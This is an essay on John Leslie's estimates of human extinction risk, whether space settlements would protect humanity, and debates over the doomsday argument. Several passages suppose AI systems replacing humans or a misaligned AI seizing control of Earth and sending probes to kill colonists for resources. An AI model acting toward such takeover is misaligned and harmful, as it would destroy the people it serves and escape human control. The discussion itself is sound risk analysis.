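# John Leslie on space colonization and the risk of human extinction

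## Why Leslie thought the next few centuries unusually dangerous

John Leslie is a Canadian philosopher and professor emeritus at the University of Guelph in Ontario. He has worked largely on cosmology, including why there is a universe at all, whether there are many, and what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe this one. According to Closer To Truth's *John Leslie*, his interests also include the need to save humankind from annihilation and the use of probability theory to judge how long it will last. *The End of the World* (1996) covers both. It surveys the ways humans might die out, then discusses why anyone should want human history to continue and how to estimate the risk that it won't.

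Leslie expected that if humanity survived, it would spread throughout its galaxy and have an enormous future. But he also defended the doomsday argument, according to which such a long and populous future is improbable because it would put everyone alive now among the very earliest humans. John Reilly (1998), writing in *The Long View*, read Leslie's book as an attempt to make people re-estimate the risks rather than to prove that doom is coming, and thought Leslie had high hopes for the galactic future.

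Doom Soon is Leslie's term for the hypothesis that humans die out before galactic colonization has properly begun. In *'Doom soon' scenarios* (2002), he explained that this "could well mean doom during the next few centuries". His term for the rival hypothesis, that humanity lasts far longer and most humans are still to be born, is Doom Delayed. The philosopher Mark Greenberg, reviewing the book in *Apocalypse not just now* (London Review of Books, 1999), used 2150 as a sample date for Doom Soon and "thousands of billions" as a possible total population on Doom Delayed. Reilly suspected that Leslie had chosen the date of 2150 arbitrarily. The astronomer Carl Sagan's term "time of perils" means a period of unusually high extinction risk that ends either in extinction or in lasting safety.

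Leslie called "the next one and a half centuries" a "period of grave danger", and thought that humans who came through it would have an "excellent chance" of surviving "for very many further millennia". *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) quotes these words from page 203 of the 1998 paperback. Leslie was making two claims, that the risk is high now and that it will be low later, and a person could easily accept one without the other. He spent far more effort on the present danger than on the later safety.

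### The dangers

Ronald Bracewell (1996), in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review for Times Higher Education, reproduced Leslie's list of 23 dangers, which is followed by a separate group of risks from philosophy. Seven are dangers that Leslie took to be well recognised: nuclear, biological and chemical war, loss of the ozone layer, greenhouse warming, pollution and disease. Seven are natural, among them volcanoes, asteroids, a nearby supernova and an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud. The other nine are mostly of human making, such as accidents with genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers or physics experiments, but they also include annihilation by extraterrestrials and an unwillingness to rear children. Reilly reports Leslie's calculation that the human race would be extinct by 2400 if everyone had Germany's birth rate. "Something-we-know-not-what" appears twice, once for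 nature and once for human activity.

Leslie thought germ warfare the most likely cause of an early end to humanity. In the 2002 article he argued that genetic engineers could easily design lethal organisms, and that a single bottle of tiny beads could yield as much virus as once required a large factory, so germs could become "the poor man's atomic bomb". He cited experiments dating from 1948 as showing that a few aircraft spraying a disease such as smallpox could infect almost everybody in Britain. An aggressor might vaccinate its own people and find that the vaccine failed. A nation losing a war might risk killing everyone, or a terrorist group might threaten to kill everyone and then do it. Disaster could also come by accident. Leslie cited a recent case in which Australian researchers modified a mousepox virus and mistakenly produced a strain that killed every mouse it infected.

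Leslie makes a good case for a catastrophe without precedent but a weaker one for extinction, because it is hard to get from a great many deaths to everyone's death. In an earlier article, *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) used the example of myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. If a human disease had been as deadly and all 5.7 billion people then alive had caught it, more than 11 million would have survived. The mousepox strain left no survivors among the infected, but a disease of that kind would still have to reach every island and remote valley. Bracewell raised a similar doubt about pollution, asking whether the emptier parts of the world would not save the species, and reported Leslie's answer that some effects of pollution are truly global. Unlike those effects, a disease would not automatically reach everyone.

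Leslie feared that greenhouse warming, which would affect the whole planet, could run away. As land and continental shelves warm, they release methane, which he put at some 30 times as powerful a warmer as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule. This causes further warming, which releases more methane. Dying vegetation leaves bare ground that heats up further, and water vapour, which now forms clouds that on balance cool the Earth, could start to warm it. As the worst case, Leslie cited James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, who had written of an Earth heated to near the boiling point of water.

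A loop of this kind does not have to run away, however. If each degree of warming releases enough gas to add another half a degree, an initial degree leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never passes two degrees. The warming has no limit only if each degree causes at least one more. Leslie described the loop but did not estimate its strength, which determines whether it runs away. He wrote that "numerous climatologists" expected a large chance of a runaway if emissions continued, and complained that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had neglected worst cases for the sake of a consensus that would sway politicians. His complaint is a fair reason to look harder at the worst cases, but it isn't evidence that they are likely.

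One danger on Leslie's list comes from physics experiments. He wrote in 2002 that most physicists think scalar fields fill what we call empty space. Such a field has a strength at each point but no direction. Nobody notices it because its strength is the same everywhere, but the properties of every atom depend on it. The field may be "metastable", like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside, and a violent enough experiment could dislodge it. A tiny bubble of changed space would then expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, including any space colonies.

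Leslie said that the danger from high-energy physics experiments might be illusory. He accepted the standard argument that experiments are safe below the energies at which cosmic rays already collide without doing harm, and accelerators in 2002 fell short of those energies by a factor of perhaps several million. He worried about later experiments, because the physicist Steven Weinberg had discussed using lasers to give a single particle about as much energy as a full tank of petrol. Leslie was less ready to accept the cosmic-ray argument for a related accident, in which a lump of "quark matter" made in an accelerator converts everything it touches into more of itself. He argued that cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, which could decay before they met enough ordinary matter to grow.

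Leslie placed many of these exotic risks outside the 150 years he called gravely dangerous. He reported that some physicists expected the energies needed to upset the vacuum to be reached within two centuries. He thought "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines get out of hand, was probably two or three centuries away. His claim about those 150 years therefore rests mainly on war, disease, environmental collapse and computers.

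Leslie wrote only briefly about computers, though in the February 1996 article he called them the main threat in the near future. He was concerned partly about reliance on computers, which controlled nuclear weapons to a degree that governments kept secret and ran information systems whose breakdown might be catastrophic. In correspondence with the philosopher Quentin Smith, he cited press forecasts that 45,000 mainframes might crash at the millennium, which did not happen. He was also concerned that computers might replace humans. People working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and several had suggested that it might be good if computers replaced all of us, since they would be smarter, happier and longer-lived. At least one expert claimed to be working towards this, and Leslie added that the "computers might soon be working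 towards it themselves". He objected that nobody knows whether a computer, however clever, would be conscious, and that without consciousness it would not have a life worth living.

He blamed bad philosophy for some of that enthusiasm and listed it as a danger in its own right. Many philosophers, he wrote, treat ethics as a way of reducing conflicts between whatever people exist, and conclude that the merely possible people of future generations have no right to be born. On this view, the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. Others go further, holding that since any human population will contain some unhappy people, it would be better to have none. Leslie joked that these doctrines threaten our survival only if anyone listens to philosophers. But he had a serious point, which Reilly thought the most valuable part of the book. Survival may depend on leaders making sacrifices,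 by cutting emissions or not retaliating against a nuclear strike, and they have less reason to do so if they accept a theory that gives no weight to future people.

### The probabilities

Leslie published several figures for the overall risk, which are easy to confuse because they cover different periods and take different things into account. Smith (1998) asked him about the book's figure and printed the answer in a note in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*. Leslie put the risk at 5 per cent before considering the doomsday argument and at 30 per cent, the figure implied in the book, after considering it. He would have gone higher if he had not believed that the universe may well be indeterministic.

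| Figure | Where Leslie gave it | Period | Doomsday argument included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent risk of extinction | Article, February 1996 | Five centuries | No |
| 40 per cent risk of extinction | Article, February 1996 | Five centuries | Yes |
| Survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" | Book, 1996 | Five centuries | Yes |
| About 80 per cent chance of survival | Article, October 2002 | Millions of years | No |

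The article with the 40 per cent figure came out a month before the book. The two estimates are not strictly inconsistent, since "perhaps as high as" allows for a lower chance of survival, but a ten-point gap between figures published so close together suggests that they are rough. Leslie's tone also varied. According to the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999), he still thought that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving five centuries. Three years later he wrote that Doom Soon "quite probably" awaits us. Both statements can be true under his definition of Doom Soon, since a species that lasted 600 years and then died out without leaving its own neighbourhood would fit both.

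The 2002 figure is the most revealing of the four because it depends on the danger being temporary. A 5 per cent risk over five centuries is roughly one chance in 10,000 each year. If that yearly risk continued, the chance of lasting a million years would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, which has more than forty zeros after the decimal point. For humanity to have an 80 per cent chance of surviving even one million years, the yearly risk after the first five centuries would have to drop below one in five million. Leslie gave the two figures six years apart and may have changed his mind in between, but some such drop has to happen if the coming centuries are dangerous and the long-run odds are good. The obvious candidate for its cause is the spread through the galaxy that he expected of any human race that survived so long.

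Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, criticized how Leslie reached his total. He complained that after so much discussion of risk assessment and Bayesian analysis, Leslie merely tells readers what he "feels inclined to say". Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, arguing that the total "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell answered that actuaries routinely take several risks of death, each with its own probability distribution, and calculate the combined chance of death each year and, from that, life expectancy.

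He was right about the arithmetic, since four dangers of 30 per cent each add up to an impossible 120 per cent, but the risks should not be added. If they are independent, the chance of surviving all four is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24 per cent, so the total risk is 76 per cent. A total calculated this way cannot exceed 100 per cent, however many dangers are listed. So the reason that Bracewell quotes from Leslie is not a good one.

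There were better reasons not to rely on the calculation. It assumes that the dangers are independent, but Leslie thought they were linked, since he expected a polluted, collapsing environment to increase the temptation to go to war. Without knowing how the dangers are linked, one can say only that the total risk lies somewhere from the largest single risk to the sum of them all. For five dangers of 5 per cent each, that is 5 to 25 per cent. More basically, an actuary starts from records of many deaths, and there are no records of human extinctions, so the inputs would also have been guesses.

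Leslie was not alone in guessing. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, judged that no published estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. One method they assessed was simple elicitation, which amounts to asking someone for a number. Leslie reached his own estimate in more or less this way, by asking himself. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 quantified claims across 13 kinds of hazard.

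Even so, the exercise Bracewell wanted would have been a useful check. If a total risk of 5 per cent over five centuries were divided evenly among 23 independent dangers, each would carry a risk of about 0.2 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the "repeated assessments of high risk in case after case" that Bracewell found in the book. Either most of the dangers are much smaller than Leslie's descriptions suggest, or 5 per cent was too low. Leslie insisted that he had not simply made up the figure, but the article in which he says so lists the dangers without giving a probability for any of them.

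Any error in the starting risk of 5 per cent also affects the final figure of 40 per cent. Going from 5 to 40 per cent multiplies the odds of extinction by nearly 13. The same multiplication would turn a starting risk of 1 per cent into about 11 per cent, and a starting risk of 20 per cent into about 76 per cent.

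## Whether settlements beyond Earth would protect humanity

Leslie's long-run odds are good only if the yearly risk of extinction falls steeply after the dangerous centuries. The usual explanation for such a fall is that humans will no longer all live on one planet. Sagan gave this explanation right after introducing the time of perils, writing that every surviving civilization must become spacefaring for the sake of "staying alive". Elon Musk has named this reduction in risk as one of the main reasons for colonizing Mars. The philosopher David Thorstad cites both of them in *High risk, low reward* before arguing against the idea.

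The argument has three premises. First, most dangers that could kill everyone on a planet would affect only that planet. Second, settlements elsewhere can become self-sufficient enough to survive without Earth. Third, a disaster at one settlement does not make a disaster at another more likely. If all three hold, only a long run of bad luck could destroy every settlement at about the same time, and the survivors of a smaller disaster could resettle the empty worlds.

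Leslie does not set the argument out this way in his articles, and the premises about self-sufficiency and independence are a reconstruction. He comes closest in 2002, when he imagines people in spaceships congratulating themselves on having escaped an Earth ruined by pollution. He assumes that the pollution won't follow them, which is the first premise. He then says that "not even beginning to colonise the galaxy" would ensure survival if space itself is unstable. The words "not even" suggest that he thought colonization a strong protection against other dangers. John Allemang wrote in a Quill and Quire review of the 1996 book that Leslie accepted the colonization of the solar system "as a given".

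More often, Leslie described space colonization as something humans would achieve if they survived, not as the means of their survival. In the abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), he wrote that the human race "will probably start to spread across its galaxy" if it "survives for a little longer". In *Doom Sooner or Later*, a review of a book by the physicist Freeman Dyson, he described Dyson's hopes for the colonization of many galaxies and remarked that humans would first have to survive the next few centuries.

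In 1996 Leslie thought that colonizing the whole galaxy "could take just a few million years", and in 2002 he suggested it might take as little as 600,000. The galaxy's disc is roughly 100,000 light years across, so settlers who crossed it in 600,000 years would have to average about a sixth of the speed of light, including stops. But the period of grave danger Leslie describes lasts only 150 years, so any settlement that helped during that period would have to be inside the solar system.

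### Local and shared risk

A local risk is one that can destroy a single settlement without harming the others, while a shared risk can destroy every settlement, however far apart they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each settlement faces a local risk of 10 per cent per century and that all of them face a shared risk of 1 per cent.

A single planet then has a 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 chance of surviving a century, and a 0.891¹⁰ chance, or about 0.32, of surviving ten. If there are ten settlements, the chance that local disasters destroy all of them in the same century is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. As long as the survivors re-establish any lost settlement before the next century begins, the shared risk is almost the only threat to humanity's survival. Humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries is therefore about 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90.

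| Number of settlements | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The second and third settlements bring nearly all of the benefit, and no number of settlements can raise the chance of surviving a hundred centuries above 0.37. Cutting the risk shared by all settlements from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per century would raise that limit to 0.90.

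Replacing lost settlements also matters a great deal. Without replacements, ten settlements would have only about one chance in 10,000 of leaving any survivors after a hundred centuries, because each would eventually suffer its own disaster.

Leslie's long-run odds require a yearly extinction risk of one in five million, or about one in 50,000 per century. Spreading people across separate settlements could reduce the risk from local disasters below that level. But the risk shared by all settlements would have to be that low even without dispersal.

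*Optimized O'Neill/Glaser Model for Human Population of Space*, a paper in NASA's archive, similarly compares one planet with many habitats. It concludes that the probability of extinction is high "in this generation" unless humans expand into multiple independent habitats. The protection depends on the habitats being independent.

### Which of Leslie's dangers are local?

Volcanoes, asteroid impacts, the loss of the ozone layer and runaway warming are local to Earth. The quark-matter accident is also local, since the growing lump has no obvious way of crossing to another planet. A nearby supernova would expose people on Mars to much the same radiation as people on Earth, although those on Mars would already be living behind shielding. People in a distant star system might escape altogether. Grey goo would stay on one planet unless a ship carried it.

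Settlements beyond Earth would give partial protection against germ warfare. A voyage to Mars takes months, which would act as a quarantine against most natural diseases. But people who wanted to kill everyone could send the germs deliberately, or choose a disease with a long incubation period. Low birth rates and the philosophical doctrines that worried Leslie could spread to settlements by radio or arrive with the settlers.

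The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), says that disease, war and tyranny are correlated across planets, so that trouble on one makes trouble on the others somewhat more likely. A correlated danger can be split into a local part and a shared part. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance per century of an engineered plague, and a one in five chance that it reaches every settlement. The plague then adds 2 percentage points to the shared risk, which is twice the total shared risk in the table. Settlements would still prevent four out of five extinctions from this cause, but the remaining fifth would account for most of the long-run risk of extinction.

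Leslie's own example of a shared risk is vacuum metastability, the danger that a physics experiment could release a bubble of changed space expanding at nearly the speed of light. His travellers see the bubble coming and "a few seconds later, it overtakes them". The warning is short because light from the bubble arrives only just before the bubble itself. If the bubble moved at 99.9999 per cent of the speed of light, a settlement 100 light years away would have less than an hour between first seeing it and being overtaken. Spreading out would let that settlement survive for a century after Earth's destruction, but it could not use the time to prepare because it would not know the bubble was coming.

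The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), regards the metastable vacuum as "pure speculation", because physicists lack a complete theory of fields at the highest energies. He adds that risk analysts accept a man-made risk if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one. That natural risk is traditionally an asteroid impact that causes human extinction, which has about one chance in 100 million of happening per year. By that test, he thinks, people need not worry. But the test doesn't show that the risk from an experiment more violent than any cosmic-ray collision would be small enough to accept, and such experiments were the ones that worried Leslie.

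### Thorstad's objection and Rendall's reply

Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would greatly reduce natural risks, since an asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But he objects that people who think the present is dangerous mostly worry about other risks. Ord, for instance, puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with natural risks contributing one in 10,000 and climate change one in 1,000. If settlements eliminated both, the total would fall only from about 16.7 per cent to 16.6 per cent.

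Most of the remaining risk comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours). Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth and then be unable to deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He finds it equally hard to believe that terrorists could kill everyone on Earth but fail to get their pathogen to another planet. He grants Ćirković's point that a civilization spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another star. But he thinks such a spread is many millennia away, too late to end a short period of danger.

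The objection also applies to Leslie, because he ranked germ warfare first and called computers the main threat in the near future. But it is weaker against him than against Ord in one respect, because settlements would protect against runaway warming and environmental collapse, which Leslie took far more seriously than Ord does.

Rendall replies that most settlements might well be vulnerable, but that only a few need to survive for humanity to survive. Misaligned AI could be transmitted between planets at the speed of light, but someone at the other end would have to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and might cut off contact. Some might use their own superintelligent systems to block messages, and others might give up modern technology. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10 per cent chance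 of isolating itself, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

In the comments under Rendall's post, the reader titotal answered that a hostile AI would not need anyone to receive it, because sending an automated probe to kill colonists is much easier than sending the colonists, and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in ten years. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits on the far side of the solar system, and that distance should favour the defenders. According to titotal, the question of motive arises on Earth too. If an AI would kill the isolated people of North Sentinel Island because it wanted every resource for computing, it would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto.

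On this point titotal has the better argument, at least for settlements within the solar system. An AI that killed people only to stop them from interfering might spare a distant, silent settlement. But distance and silence would offer little protection against an AI seeking matter and energy, and an AI that had already defeated all of Earth would probably have little difficulty defeating a small colony.

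Isolation also has a drawback that Rendall does not discuss. Settlements that refuse all contact cannot resettle each other's worlds after a population dies out. With a local risk of 10 per cent per century, ten isolated settlements would have about a 99 per cent chance of leaving at least one survivor after ten centuries, even better than the connected settlements in the table. After a hundred centuries, that chance would fall to roughly one in 3,800, even with no shared risk. They could improve their chances by spreading out over their own worlds, which would lower the local risk. Giving up technology would make that harder, and another commenter, Kai Williams, pointed out that people on other planets would probably need technology at least as advanced as today's just to stay alive.

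### Whether expansion would create new dangers

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres make the more basic objection that expansion could raise the total risk. Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that some technologies are too dangerous to pursue. Centauri Dreams' review of the book replies that people will develop these technologies whether or not they go into space. Companies and governments are already pursuing nanotechnology, for example, which would be useful in space but isn't essential there.

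That reply works for nanotechnology but not for technologies specific to space. Thorstad mentions asteroid deflection, which Ord and others think it unwise to research. The same methods would also be useful in mining and war, and these uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than deflection is to turn one away.

Deudney also expects war between the settlements. Rendall quotes his comparison of the settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Deudney thinks energy weapons might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth, though he accepts that greater distances would rule out a near-instant strike. Rendall answers that distance removes reasons for war as well as opportunities. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight because they have so little to do with each other.

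Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would eventually evolve into many posthuman species with different minds, religions and politics. No government could keep order across the distances between them, so they would live in the condition the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described, in which everyone fears attack because nobody can prevent it. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* traces Torres's argument to Deudney's work.

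Ćirković makes several replies to Torres:

- An attacker would face enormous delays and supply problems, while the defenders could destroy whatever was worth stealing. An attacker who wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead.
- Torres speaks of weapons that could destroy galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and the process would last tens of millions of years.
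- Posthuman diversity is likely to develop on Earth anyway, where enemies would be much closer together. Preventing it would require a repressive government.
- Aggression is a product of natural selection, and Ćirković expects beings who no longer evolve that way to leave it behind.

The reply about plunder is convincing. The reply about aggression does less to answer Torres, because in a Hobbesian world even peaceful people have a reason to strike first if they cannot tell what their neighbours intend. Ćirković can argue that defence is easier than attack over interstellar distances, which would reduce that fear, but his case is weaker for the first settlements. He calls the communication delays of minutes or hours within the solar system "rather trivial", and argues from this that a colony on Mars would not drift apart from Earth and become its enemy. If so, Mars would also be close enough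 to share Earth's wars, software and ideologies, and the settlements that could be built soonest would be the most likely to fail together with Earth.

Even if settlements never fight, adding more of them could increase the risk they share. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* takes up the novelist Charlie Stross's suggestion that a single colony could release self-copying probes that destroy all the others. If so, each new settlement is another place where someone could cause a universal disaster. Suppose each settlement has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of doing so. The shared risk per century is then 1 per cent for ten settlements, as in the table, and 63 per cent for a thousand. With the same 10 per cent local risk as before, three settlements would have a 67 per cent chance of surviving a hundred centuries, compared with 37 per cent for ten. It is unknown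 whether any such disaster is physically possible, but if one is, spreading across the galaxy would be more dangerous than stopping at a few worlds.

### How soon settlements could help

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Joseph Gottlieb (2023) counts only self-sustaining colonies as colonization. Nobody has built one. The only people living in space are small crews on orbiting stations who depend on supplies from Earth. Common Dreams (2021) reported that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, believed humans could develop the technology for self-sufficient settlements on other planets by 2100. Building the settlements would take longer.

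Leslie's century and a half of grave danger, counted from his book's publication in 1996, ends in about 2146. Even if a self-sufficient settlement were working by 2100, more than two-thirds of that period would already have passed. A settlement could help somewhat earlier if it only had to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth, as a commenter, Arepo, suggested to Rendall. But refuges and food stockpiles on Earth could provide much of the same protection without space travel. Ćirković agrees that they could prolong humanity's survival, although he thinks many such measures would work better in space.

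## Why a vast future in space looks improbable on the doomsday argument

Settlements can protect humanity only if humans survive long enough to build them, and the doomsday argument is a reason to doubt that they will. The British cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. By his own account, he was working "only from rumours about how Carter was running it" (*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*). The astrophysicist Richard Gott and the physicist H. B. Nielsen reached similar arguments by other routes.

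The argument has four premises:

1. You should reason as if you were a random member of all the humans who will ever live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, calls the general form of this rule, which covers observers of any kind, the self-sampling assumption.
2. Your birth rank, meaning your position in the order of all human births, is about 60 billion.
3. A random human is far more likely to have so low a birth rank if humanity dies out soon than if it lasts for ages and fills the galaxy.
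4. Evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis that made the evidence more likely.

Doom Soon is therefore more probable than the known dangers alone would suggest. The usual analogy is an urn that is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million. If you draw a ball at random and it is number 7, the chance that the urn holds only ten balls rises to 99.999 per cent. Leslie supported the first premise by arguing that if every human believed that they were among the first millionth of all humans, "only one in a million would be right".

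### Leslie's figures

In February 1996 Leslie gave the numbers needed for a calculation. About one in ten of all the humans who had ever lived were alive at the time, so our position would be ordinary if humanity died out shortly. If humanity lasted much longer, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when we did, or fewer than one in ten million. His starting risk of Doom Soon was 5 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the evidence on that hypothesis, then divides by the total:

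0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.98

So a risk of 5 per cent becomes one of 98 per cent. A galactic future makes the result more extreme, because each additional person in it would make our own position more exceptional.

| Share of all humans living as early as we do, if humanity lasts | Doom Soon, starting from 5 per cent | Starting risk at which the two outcomes end up equally likely |
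|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.1 per cent | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 per cent | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.998 per cent | about 1 in a million |

The middle row uses the share that Leslie gave in 2010 for a galactic future. If he was right, a person who accepts the argument at full strength can expect humans to colonize the galaxy only if the known dangers add up to less than about one chance in 10,000.

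Gott was even more pessimistic, putting the chance of colonizing the galaxy at about one in a billion. Bostrom objects that Gott ignored everything else we know about humanity's prospects, whereas Leslie started from an estimate of the actual dangers and then adjusted it.

Leslie's own answer of 40 per cent raises the odds of Doom Soon by a factor of only about 13, not 1,000. A small part of the gap arises because his figures of 5 per cent and one in ten cover different periods. The 5 per cent covers five centuries, in which perhaps another 65 billion people would be born. People alive in 1996 would then make up about one in 22 of all humans, not one in ten. Correcting for this lowers the calculated probability of Doom Soon only to 96 per cent.

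### Does indeterminism justify the smaller shift?

Leslie's reason for the lower figure was indeterminism, the view that the present does not settle everything that will happen. An urn contains a definite number of balls when someone draws from it, but if humanity's survival depends on events not yet settled, there is no suitably guaranteed "fact of the matter" about how many humans will ever live, as Leslie put it in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*. Even then, he thought, the argument gives us reason not to believe that a long future "is as good as determined". In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008) he went further, saying that such arguments may fail to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world.

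One way to quantify this is to apply the full shift in proportion to your confidence that the outcome is already settled. If that confidence is 38 per cent, the weighted average of 98 per cent (settled) and 5 per cent (open) is about 40 per cent, which fits Leslie's remarks quite well.

But the averaging leaves out a step. If your birth rank is evidence about how long humanity will last, it is also evidence about whether the future is settled. In an open future you can be a random member only of the people born so far, so living now is unsurprising, whereas in a settled and very long future it is extremely surprising. Bayes' rule therefore shifts most of the probability of a settled long future elsewhere, mainly to an open one. Starting from the same 38 per cent, the risk of Doom Soon is only 8 per cent, and a risk of 40 per cent would require 92 per cent confidence that the future is settled.

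*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* starts instead from the possible chances that a species like ours dies out early, and works out how our early position should change our view of which chance is correct. With two equally likely outcomes, the standard argument gives early extinction a probability of 99.9 per cent. If every value of the underlying chance is equally plausible, the result is 86 per cent. If middling values are more plausible, it can be as low as 66 per cent. On this approach, your confidence in early extinction never exceeds the highest chance you took seriously at the start.

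We can apply the same method to Leslie's 5 per cent. Suppose you think there is one chance in ten that the risk is 50 per cent, and otherwise no risk. The argument then raises 5 per cent to only 9 per cent. For it to raise the figure to 40 per cent, you would have to think that doom is either almost certain (above 90 per cent) or not a danger at all. Indeterminism could therefore justify a reduction as large as Leslie's, or a larger one, but his 40 per cent is still a judgement rather than a calculated result.

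Bostrom does not accept that indeterminism weakens the argument. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Ken Olum (2000) points out that if it did, the risk of extinction would depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, since some are deterministic and others are not. Yet the choice of interpretation should make no difference to any process that might kill us.

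### Are we a random sample?

Mark Greenberg disputed the first premise in the London Review of Books. He argued that drawing ball 3 favours the smaller urn only if every ball had an equal chance of being drawn and ball 3 was certain to be in the urn even if it held only ten balls. If those ten could have been any ten of the numbers from 1 to 100, drawing a 3 would be no evidence that the urn holds only ten.

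Nobody selected us at random from all past, present and future humans, so the first condition seems to fail. Greenberg argued that even if it holds, the second does not. Suppose you could have had any birth rank among trillions of people. Most of those people would never exist if humanity died out soon, so you cannot assume that you would have existed in that case. If instead your place among the early humans was guaranteed, you would be living now whether or not humanity died out soon, so your birth rank would not be evidence for either outcome.

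Leslie replied that the only relevant probability is the chance of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, he said that only the actual course of history matters and that a vast future would make us exceptionally early even if we could not have been born later. Greenberg answered that this begs the question, because unless birth rank is random, Leslie is in effect just asserting that most humans will not live in the future.

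Leslie could have given a better reply using a thought experiment from his own book, which Bostrom (1996) retells in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. You are in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank. If you learned that it was 500 billion, you would know that humanity had not died out after 100 billion births. Since a high rank would rule out that early extinction, a low rank must make it more probable. The argument requires only that you didn't know your rank, not that anyone picked you at random.

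The reply works for someone who really is in the chamber, but Bostrom later doubted that it applies to us. We have always known roughly when we live, and he could not find a suitable situation in which someone would lack that knowledge but still know everything else they do about the dangers. In *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2003) treats any assumption about sampling as an empirical claim with testable consequences, and concludes that the ones behind Leslie's and Gott's arguments fail the tests.

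### Is your existence evidence of a long future?

The chamber also raises the question of how likely a long future should seem before you learn your birth rank. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If a long future would contain 1,000 times as many people, your existence multiplies its odds by 1,000. Learning your low birth rank then divides those odds by 1,000, and the risk of Doom Soon returns to 5 per cent. Dennis Dieks first raised this objection to the doomsday argument, and Olum defends it.

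Olum explains the disagreement with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie would give heads a probability of one half before you saw the room number and 99 per cent afterwards. Olum would give tails 99 per cent before you saw the number, because there are a hundred times as many people you could be, and one half afterwards.

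According to Bostrom, Leslie replied that merely possible people do not observe anything. You could not have found yourself not existing, so you learn nothing from the fact that you exist. But if God created nobody on heads, even Leslie would have to infer from his own existence that the coin had landed tails. Olum finds it strange that the probability of tails should drop from one to one half as soon as heads produces a single person.

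Bostrom's main objection to the self-indication assumption is a case he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts the assumption tells them they don't need an experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Olum accepts this reasoning but suggests that a theory's starting probability may need to be reduced in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the advantage. Applying the same reduction to human futures would bring the doomsday argument back, so Olum would have to explain why it should apply to large universes but not to long human histories.

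Rejecting the self-indication assumption leads to equally strange results, two of which involve space colonization. Olum imagines a gambler who will fund space colonies if she wins. Fair dice give her an even chance, and the colonies would multiply the total number of humans by 1,000. On the doomsday argument, her chance of winning is about one in 1,000. He also takes from Bostrom the case of a nearby star with a 90 per cent chance of exploding. If humans firmly resolve to colonize space if and only if it explodes, the argument makes the explosion improbable, even if it has already happened and its light has not yet arrived.

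Leslie could perhaps say that the dice are undetermined and so exempt. That would not help with a case in the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom*. A device will kill everyone if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and will guarantee human survival across several planets for millions of years if it is odd. The digit is already settled, yet the argument makes it almost certain that it is even. A person could then predict a measurement in physics from their birth rank, which is hard to believe.

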